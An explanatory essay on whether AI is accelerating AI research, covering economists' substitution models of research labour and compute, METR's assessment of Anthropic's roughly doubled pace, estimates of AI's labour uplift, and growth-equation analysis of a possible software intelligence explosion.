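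Finally, the estimates describe the effect of adding workers, but AIs that do research could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, though none of them had seen such a company. Six is slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 for σ = 0.71, even without adding people or AI.

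Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which means σ is between 0.83 and 1 and, if a = 0.5, the ceiling is at least 32. He bases this partly on which ceilings seem plausible. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He calls the numbers very tentative, and a sceptic who thinks the maximum speed is low has no particular reason to accept them.

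### Which input is scarce today

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to the ceilings for a different reason. They depend on the weight a, which reflects an assumption about how scarce labour and compute are now. With σ = 0.71, the ceiling is 2.4 if a = 0.3, 5.7 if a = 0.5 and 20 if a = 0.7. Setting a at 0.5 assumes that labour and compute matter equally at the moment of the calculation. Greenblatt thinks this would be an astonishing coincidence, since compute has been growing much faster than the workforce.

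He illustrates the problem by imagining a world with all of today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as good as a typical AI company employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone in that world could also set a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5 and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress at most four times as fast as Bob. This is absurd, because ordinary human companies already make progress far more than four times as fast as Bob would. Davidson replies that nobody in Bob's world would pay for more chips, since Bob couldn't use the ones he had, so it would be obvious that a was not 0.5. In the real world, companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and those researchers keep asking for more compute. Both inputs evidently still help, so roughly equal weights are a reasonable starting point.

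Greenblatt's argument from history is harder to answer. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current boom, while research labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Compute per unit of labour therefore rose at least 10,000-fold. If σ were 0.71 and the weights were equal today, labour's weight in 2012 would have been only about 2.5%, and 10% more researchers across the whole field would have sped up progress by only about 0.25%. The formula also implies that compute's share of research spending fell from about 98% to 50% as chips became cheaper and more plentiful, but companies have kept spending heavily on compute.

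Davidson found this objection compelling against the simple version of the formula, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he doubts that it works as well against the version that counts near-frontier experiments. He guesses that the number of these experiments has stayed level or fallen slightly over the past decade, while labour, adjusted for duplicated effort and declining average quality, has grown about tenfold. If σ = 0.71 and the weights are equal now, labour's weight would have fallen from about 72% to 50% over that decade. That fall isn't absurd, and the rising weight of experiments fits the growth in compute budgets.

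The same figures weaken Davidson's argument that a bottleneck would already have slowed progress. In this version of the formula, a tenfold increase in labour would have made research about four times as fast over the decade, even if the number of frontier-sized experiments had not grown. That speed-up could have hidden a growing shortage of experiments, and further growth in labour would speed research up less.

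In another thought experiment, which applies to both versions, Greenblatt imagines a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's, and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company would probably make progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps by a factor of ten. By symmetry, a company whose staff were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as its best researcher, might make progress ten times faster. It would be strange if the gains from better researchers stopped at exactly the level of the people OpenAI happens to employ.

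Davidson considers this probably the strongest argument against a low ceiling on near-frontier experiments. Rejecting it would mean holding that the slow company would gain nothing from additional chips. He finds that hard to believe, because the company could still run automated searches over many designs or do all its tests at large scale. Greenblatt himself suggests that there could still be a ceiling if extra compute always helps but the gain from extra labour runs out at some multiple that hardly depends on the amount of compute. He finds such a model somewhat plausible, although it would mean that extra labour eventually becomes worthless even in a laboratory that expands its staff and chips together.

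Company budgets provide a rough check on a. If a company spends its research money well, the last dollar spent on staff helps as much as the last dollar spent on chips, and the weight of each input equals its share of the spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which $2.9 billion was left for staff and everything else after compute. Even if all of that had gone to researchers, labour's share of research spending would have been about 41%, and the ceiling at σ = 0.71 would fall from 5.7 to 3.8. The true weight of labour could be higher, because some of the research compute went into final training runs and excellent researchers can be hard to hire at any salary. Still, nothing in the budget indicates that labour is by far the scarcer input, as a very high ceiling at low σ would require.

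### Greenblatt's working model

For his own estimates Greenblatt uses a formula without a ceiling. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he takes the pace of algorithmic progress to be proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

This is the σ = 1 case with a = 0.55. He thinks it roughly holds for increases of less than about 30-fold, and that the true relationship could be quite different beyond that.

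A "labour" value of 4 here means that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt distinguishes this from making the company four times as large, which would help much less because people working in parallel get in each other's way. It also differs from having AI do three quarters of the work, because some of that may be work nobody would have bothered with before.

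If employees become four times as fast and compute stays the same, algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Greenblatt attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. Overall progress therefore speeds up by a factor of about ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75.

He is unsure about the exponents, and considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference:

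| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic progress with 4× labour | Overall progress with 4× labour | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 2.15× | 1.75× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.6× | 2.1× | 3.7× |

According to Greenblatt, doubling overall progress takes about eight times the labour in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Over the range he trusts, uncertainty about the exponent matters more than uncertainty about σ. With 30 times the labour, the three exponents give algorithmic speed-ups of 2.8, 6.5 and 10.8. With equal weights, raising σ from 0.71 to 1 increases the speed-up only from 3.2 to 5.5.

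Under the formula, a company with more research labour also has more reason to buy chips, because a fourfold rise in labour makes an extra unit of experiment compute yield about 2.15 times as much additional progress. The resulting growth in compute makes it hard to tell how much of an observed acceleration comes from AI. METR credited AI with about 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's formula to argue that the share falls below half once growth in research compute is included.

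### An experiment to measure σ

A laboratory could measure σ by assigning both inputs at random. It might give several dozen research teams the same task, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a given quality. It would randomly give each team one, ten or a hundred times a standard allowance of AI labour, and set the team's experiment compute in the same way with a separate draw. The laboratory would then test each team's methods in a training run larger than the team's own compute allowed, so that improvements that only help small models would not count.

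Using several levels matters because a single comparison can't separate σ from a. If teams with ten times the labour make progress 2.4 times as fast, that fits both σ = 0.71 with a = 0.5 and σ = 1 with a = 0.39. At a hundred times the labour, the first combination gives a speed-up of 3.9 and the second about 6. At a thousand times, they give about 5 and 15.

Cutting compute would be a cheaper way to reach such extremes. In the CES formula, a team with ordinary labour and a hundredth of the compute has the same ratio of labour to compute as one with a hundred times the labour and ordinary compute. With a = 0.5, the low-compute team's pace would fall to 10% of normal if σ were 1, but to about 4% if σ were 0.71. However, very small compute budgets allow only very small models, and many of the most valuable past ideas helped much less at that size.

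The laboratory could also vary the size of the model the teams must improve. If progress depends on raw compute, a team with a fixed compute budget should do about as well with a model ten times as large. If it depends on near-frontier experiments, the larger model should slow the team as much as a tenfold cut in compute. This test would directly address the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, whereas more data of the kind they used probably would not.

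The trial would have to run long enough for teams to change how they work. Measuring progress after one month and again after six would test Jones's idea that σ rises as people reorganise. The trial would be expensive, and teams would have to keep their discoveries from each other until the end, which a company in a race might not allow. A more modest version could use a limit Anthropic has already discussed on the share of compute available to AI research agents. If a company applied such a limit to randomly chosen teams first, it would learn something about substitution at little extra cost.

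Even without a trial, published compute allocations could provide evidence about σ as AI takes over more of the research. A company would be splitting the same chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments, so we would not need to estimate wages. As each AI researcher needs less compute, the share of chips used for experiments should rise if σ is below 1 and fall if σ is above 1. For now, the split also depends on how much of the work AI can do, so Anthropic's 12% for AI-driven research could grow for years whether σ is above or below 1.

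## How far AI has already sped up AI research

No company has published a trial of that kind, so the best evidence is an outside inspection of one company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining how fast Anthropic improves its models and how much AI contributes to that pace.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

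METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not try out the unreleased models or ask to.

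Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how METR assumed difficulty is spread across the tasks, because the index has no natural unit and placing the hardest tasks further apart makes recent gains look larger. Different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

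Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model), to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate never changed than it would be from public models alone.

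When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had already suggested that Anthropic was behind on the index and caught up. He also suspected an unusually large increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times more to use and so was perhaps five times larger. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but catching up could still explain part of it.

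The benchmarks are becoming less useful because models now answer most of the questions correctly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure in public models too (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another believed hiring was probably the biggest factor.

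Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In particular, METR doesn't expect experiment compute to be a significant limit. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the details of bottlenecks, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and internal forecasts. METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster.

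Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement between Anthropic and METR adds little confirmation, since both worked from Anthropic's data.

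### From a doubled pace to a labour uplift of ten

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a colleague of the METR team but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

She starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. Let s be the share of past growth that came from algorithms, and P the factor by which overall progress has sped up. Algorithmic progress must then speed up by

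1 + (P − 1)/s

For a doubled pace (P = 2), this gives 2.5 if algorithms accounted for two thirds of past growth and 3 if they accounted for half. Cotra gets the same range, then widens it to 2–3 because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

She then accounts for experiments by assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour when experiment compute stays on its previous path. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, labour has to rise four- to ninefold.

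Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory that moves faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. Since it still hires people at about the old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift would need to be about 10, though she says substantially more or less is plausible. As in Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 10 means everyone works ten times as fast, not that the staff is ten times as large.

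Because of the squaring, the answer depends heavily on the measured pace. The table applies her first two steps to the range of speeds METR considers possible, assuming that algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of past growth.

| Overall pace | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.45× to 1.6× | 2.1× to 2.6× |
| 1.4× | 1.6× to 1.8× | 2.6× to 3.2× |
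| 2× | 2.5× to 3× | 6.3× to 9× |
| 3× | 4× to 5× | 16× to 25× |

The result is just as sensitive to the allowance for ideas getting harder to find. In the standard economic model of research, keeping algorithmic progress at 2.5 times its old rate requires research inputs to grow 2.5 times as fast as before. Suppose staff and experiment compute each used to triple every year, and compute still does. Labour would then have to grow 81-fold a year, and the uplift needed from AI would double about every two and a half months. An uplift of only 10-fold makes sense if AI's full effect is very recent, or if experiment compute has also started growing faster.

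### The contribution of experiment compute

Tadepalli argues that experiment compute should have grown faster, because faster researchers give a company reason to buy more chips or move them from other uses.

He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI multiplies labour by K. The benefit of one more unit of compute is then proportional to (K/C)^0.55, where C is the factor by which experiment compute has grown. If compute costs the same per unit however much the company uses, it pays to keep adding compute until C equals K. Algorithmic progress then speeds up by

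K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli gets AI's share below half by applying this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, which leaves 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute. Other causes account for the remaining 20%.

The same reasoning lowers the estimate of the labour uplift. Under Greenblatt's formula, labour would have to rise 5.3-fold to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast without extra experiment compute. If compute also rises 2.5-fold, labour only has to rise 2.5-fold. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, a company with that smaller labour uplift from AI but without the extra compute would be moving about 1.4 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

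The result depends on several assumptions. An AI-written summary of the argument, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), lists the main ones with Tadepalli's own estimates of how wrong they would have to be:

- **The cost of more compute.** Extra chips have to come from a tight market, from training runs or from paying customers, so each one probably costs more than the last. For AI to get 80% of the gain it shares with compute, the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold every time the company doubled its experiment compute.
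- **Substitution.** Greenblatt's formula sets σ at 1. If labour and experiments are complements, compute deserves more of the credit, and AI's share stays below 75% even if the unit cost quadruples with each doubling.
- **Speed of adjustment.** A company might be slow to move its chips. But AI would get 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli would be shocked if a leading laboratory neglected its compute that badly.
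- **The weight of labour.** If compute adjusts fully, AI's share of the joint gain equals the exponent on labour. To reach 80%, that exponent would have to be 0.8, which is higher than company budgets suggest.

The calculation also assumes that further progress is worth as much to the company as before. If each extra improvement were worth less, the company would buy fewer chips.

Tadepalli derives what Anthropic should have done, but public data only partly show what it did. METR's finding about training compute excludes experiment compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Steady fourfold growth can't explain an acceleration, because the same growth already contributed to the earlier pace. Spending may have grown faster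 than that recently, since the third-quarter figure is larger than the $8.9 billion compute bill for the whole first half of the year. But the two figures may cover different costs, and both include spending on chips that serve customers.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, then without AI both contributions would disappear, so it would be fair to credit AI with both. Tadepalli thinks METR may have counted this way. The separate shares are more useful to a government considering a cap on experiment compute, which needs to know how much of the acceleration would have remained if Anthropic had kept its AI but could not add chips.

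### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 fits what Anthropic's employees report. Their average estimate in October was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The estimates came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

Earlier surveys gave smaller numbers. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a thread about its system card quoted by the forum user wunan. By March 2026 the median was 4x, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. Anthropic wrote in the same document that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace. Both could be true, since faster staff still have to wait for experiments. But Greenblatt, writing for Redwood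 Research, thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. He also complained that Anthropic had not explained what the 4x figure meant.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned experienced open-source programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Some of that error came from inexperience with the tools, a problem that Anthropic's staff do not have. Still, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that it had been hard to get well-calibrated answers in similar surveys.

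Even accurate survey answers about AI speed-up can mislead if the question doesn't separate speed from value. If a researcher uses AI to build a chart-viewing tool in 20 minutes, and building it by hand would have taken ten hours, the speed-up is 30-fold. But if the researcher would never have spent more than an hour on the tool, AI has saved at most 40 minutes. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a May survey of AI users, defining value as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

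METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using an AI coding tool in January. A language model judged how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These estimates cover only tasks that staff chose to give to AI, including some they might otherwise have skipped, so they don't measure how much faster staff worked overall.

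### The eightfold rise in merged code

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies for research labour as a whole. The analysis is his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, and code output has risen by a factor M, the simplest model gives an uplift of M^β. Kwa takes β to be about a half and M to be 8, so the uplift is √8, or about 2.83. He assumes AI helps only with code.

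The result hardly changes if code and other research work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. (The σ in this table describes the substitution between two kinds of labour, and has nothing to do with compute.)

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
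| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The reason is that researchers choose how to spend their time. If AI makes coding 23 times as fast but people produce only eight times as much code, they must have moved most of their coding hours to other work, so they get more of that done too. If coding is only 4.8 times as fast and they still produce eight times as much code, they must be spending more time on it because they find the extra code worth having. Kwa doubts that coding is more than 23 times as fast or takes up less than 17% of people's time, so he concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

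However, lines of code are a flawed measure. AI may help more with routine code than with important code, and adjusting for this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range cuts the increase in code from 8-fold to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Some of the new code may also be barely useful and written partly for fun. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

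That figure is for the spring, and code output was rising fast, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8. Even so, an uplift of 2.5 is far below 10. In Kwa's simplest model, coding alone would give an uplift of 10 only if merged code reached a hundred times its old level. If Cotra's figure is right, AI must also be speeding up much of the planning, reading and thinking. A doubled pace, however, requires an uplift of about 2.5 if experiment compute grew in step with labour.

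### Which input is scarce now

Writing code no longer holds researchers back at Anthropic. One of them told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" (quoted by Barlark from Tadepalli's post). Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that the acceleration was more in engineering execution than in research judgement. By October, METR still found that AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs that this might change soon.

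The scarce inputs, then, are the ability to pick good ideas and interpret the results, and the compute to test those ideas. The public evidence doesn't settle which matters more. METR expects that experiment compute will not be a significant limit over the next year, but it can still be scarce today, because a company that can keep buying chips may always want more without having to slow down. The forecast would be much less reassuring to a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing.

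We also can't infer from the acceleration so far where a ceiling might be. At a tenfold labour uplift, the CES formula gives similar speed-ups with a low ceiling and with none, and the difference between them is much smaller than METR's uncertainty about the pace.

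## Whether faster research can sustain itself

METR found that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether the pace will level off or keep rising. Better algorithms make AI researchers more productive, who then find better algorithms. But laboratories find the easy improvements first. For example, developers could correct the balance between model size and training data only once, and the next gain of that size takes more work.

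### The growth equation

Economists describe this situation with an equation based on a 1995 model by Chad Jones:

Ȧ = L^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the amount by which it improves in a year, and L is research labour. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

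Ȧ/A = L^λ / A^β

If research labour never grows, the growth rate falls as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern, needing ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so L grows in step with A. Putting A in place of L gives

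Ȧ/A = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up only if the return to research, λ/β, is greater than 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the return is 1.2. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7% (a factor of 2^0.1). Progress then accelerates without any more chips or staff, but slowly at first, since efficiency has to improve about a thousandfold before the growth rate doubles.

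This result can reverse if compute for experiments is fixed. Labour has a weight of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, so research input grows only as A^0.55 when the supply of experiments is constant. The growth rate then scales as A^(0.6 × 0.55 − 0.5) = A^(−0.17), so each doubling of A lowers it by about 11%. If labour and experiments are complements, labour's weight also shrinks as AI labour grows, and progress slows even faster.

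The usual reply is that better algorithms make experiments cheaper too. If each doubling of A halves the compute that a useful experiment needs, the number of experiments also grows in step with A, and the 7% rise returns. Smaller savings give results in between:

| Compute saved per useful experiment at each doubling of A | Change in the growth rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11% |
| 29% | −2% |
| 35% | 0 |
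| 50% | +7% |

In this example, the outcome depends on whether experiments need at least 35% less compute each time algorithms become twice as efficient. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note in Forethought's analysis of the software intelligence explosion that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This does not remove the objection that only tests near the frontier matter.

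The equation is less realistic in assuming that every improvement feeds back into research at once. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the first doubling of efficiency takes two months and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. An infinite number of doublings would then take 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time needed to go around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential.

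### Eth and Davidson's estimates of the return

Researchers can estimate the return by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields. Most of these estimates come from the study that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises.

| Field | Estimated return |
|---|---|
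| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is Eth and Davidson's rough calculation. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. Its estimate has a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

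Long, detailed records of software progress are rare. Epoch AI says computer chess is an exception because of the chess engine Stockfish. The chess estimate is the only one under 1 in the table. Eth and Davidson give it less weight because the chess programs studied did not use deep learning, the method behind today's AI. They put most weight on the estimate for image recognition.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for what the data leave out. Improvements made after pretraining might double the return, and new capabilities might double it again, so their best guess is 1 to 4. Because computing power was growing throughout, they lower that guess to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is held fixed. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if AI fully automates AI research, hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

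The adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move the estimate across the threshold. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's newer estimate for language models is 1.9, with a range of about 1.1 to 3.2, but they conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that such estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models.

Progress could be fast even with a return below 1. Eth and Davidson imagine that full automation cuts the doubling time of AI software to one month. With a return of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in less than a year. With a return of 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

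### The strength of the loop today

Eth and Davidson's threshold applies once AI does all the research. Today AI does part of it, so better algorithms raise research output by less. Cunningham and colleagues handle this by splitting the loop into three parts. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

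One estimate of the return to research is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, progress slows unless each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how algorithmic efficiency affects capability. Across past models, doubling training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by the same amount. Research effort has to double over those 4.5 points, so each point has to increase it by about 15% on the logarithmic scale they use.

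Nobody has measured the remaining part, how much capability raises research effort, so the estimate is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5-fold.

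Multiplying the three parts gives a loop strength of about 0.56. A loop this weak can't keep accelerating by itself, but it can amplify growth that comes from elsewhere. An extra 1% of efficiency leads to another 0.56%, then another 0.31%, and so on. If staff and experiment compute kept growing steadily, the model implies that AI's help would eventually multiply the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, even without counting growth in training compute.

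The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. If research inputs triple each year, the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier give these results:

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency a year | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.63 | 24% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

If Ho's guess of tenfold a year is right, the threshold falls to 7%, and the estimated 9% already exceeds it. The threshold would rise if the best new algorithms help only at larger scales, because a gain in measured efficiency would then add fewer points on fixed compute than the same gain in compute.

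The 9% figure has problems too. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and the survey covers only labour. If labour has a weight of 0.55 in research, a fourfold labour uplift raises research effort about 2.1-fold, or 5% per point instead of 9%. The figure also combines survey answers from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview with a 16-point gain that measures progress to Opus 4.8, a different model.

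The gain per point may also have risen steeply, which the average would not show. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have been worth about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They cite *When AI builds itself* (2026), in which Anthropic compared AI decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time.

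### Naam's sceptical reading

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam uses the same model but thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' survey-based figure implies it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

Another method in their paper gives results closer to Naam's. It values AI's contribution by how much a company spends on it. Older studies of the trade-off between a better model and more copies suggest that one index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. Even if AI-driven research took 12% of all Anthropic's research spending, matching its share of research compute, one point would raise research effort by only about 2% to 4%. The loop would then be four to nine times too weak to sustain itself.

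This result is hard to reconcile with the staff survey. If AI makes everyone four times as productive, a company should want to spend far more than 12% of its research compute on it. Either the staff exaggerate, or spending has not yet caught up with what the newest models can do. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for AI coding suggests that spending is catching up, at least at OpenAI. With one point worth 30% more AI labour, the loop would reach the threshold once AI labour took up about half of research spending.

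Naam also argues that a steady pace of progress already takes exponentially growing resources, so laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He saw no sign of acceleration when he wrote in September, less than six weeks before METR published its assessment. He expects progress to be very rapid compared with almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

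Naam's later comparison of benchmarks with company data challenges the survey-based estimate more strongly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that the task length AI can complete with 80% reliability, as implied by index scores, is 33 times what OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times what Google found. A constant gap would not affect the loop, because the condition depends only on how much each extra index point adds to research. But Naam finds that the length of task AI can do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If he is right, an extra index point may add less to research than it seems to.

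### Efficiency and capability

The growth equation counts all research labour in one unit, so a large enough number of weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

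He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and the return on each must exceed 1.

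The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by how fast the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen. He combines this with estimates based on training and puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is 1.07, just above the threshold.

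For capability, he starts from METR's time horizons and fits a curve to the lengths of METR's test tasks. He finds that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He counts only the 46% of time-horizon growth that came from better algorithms. This gives a return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

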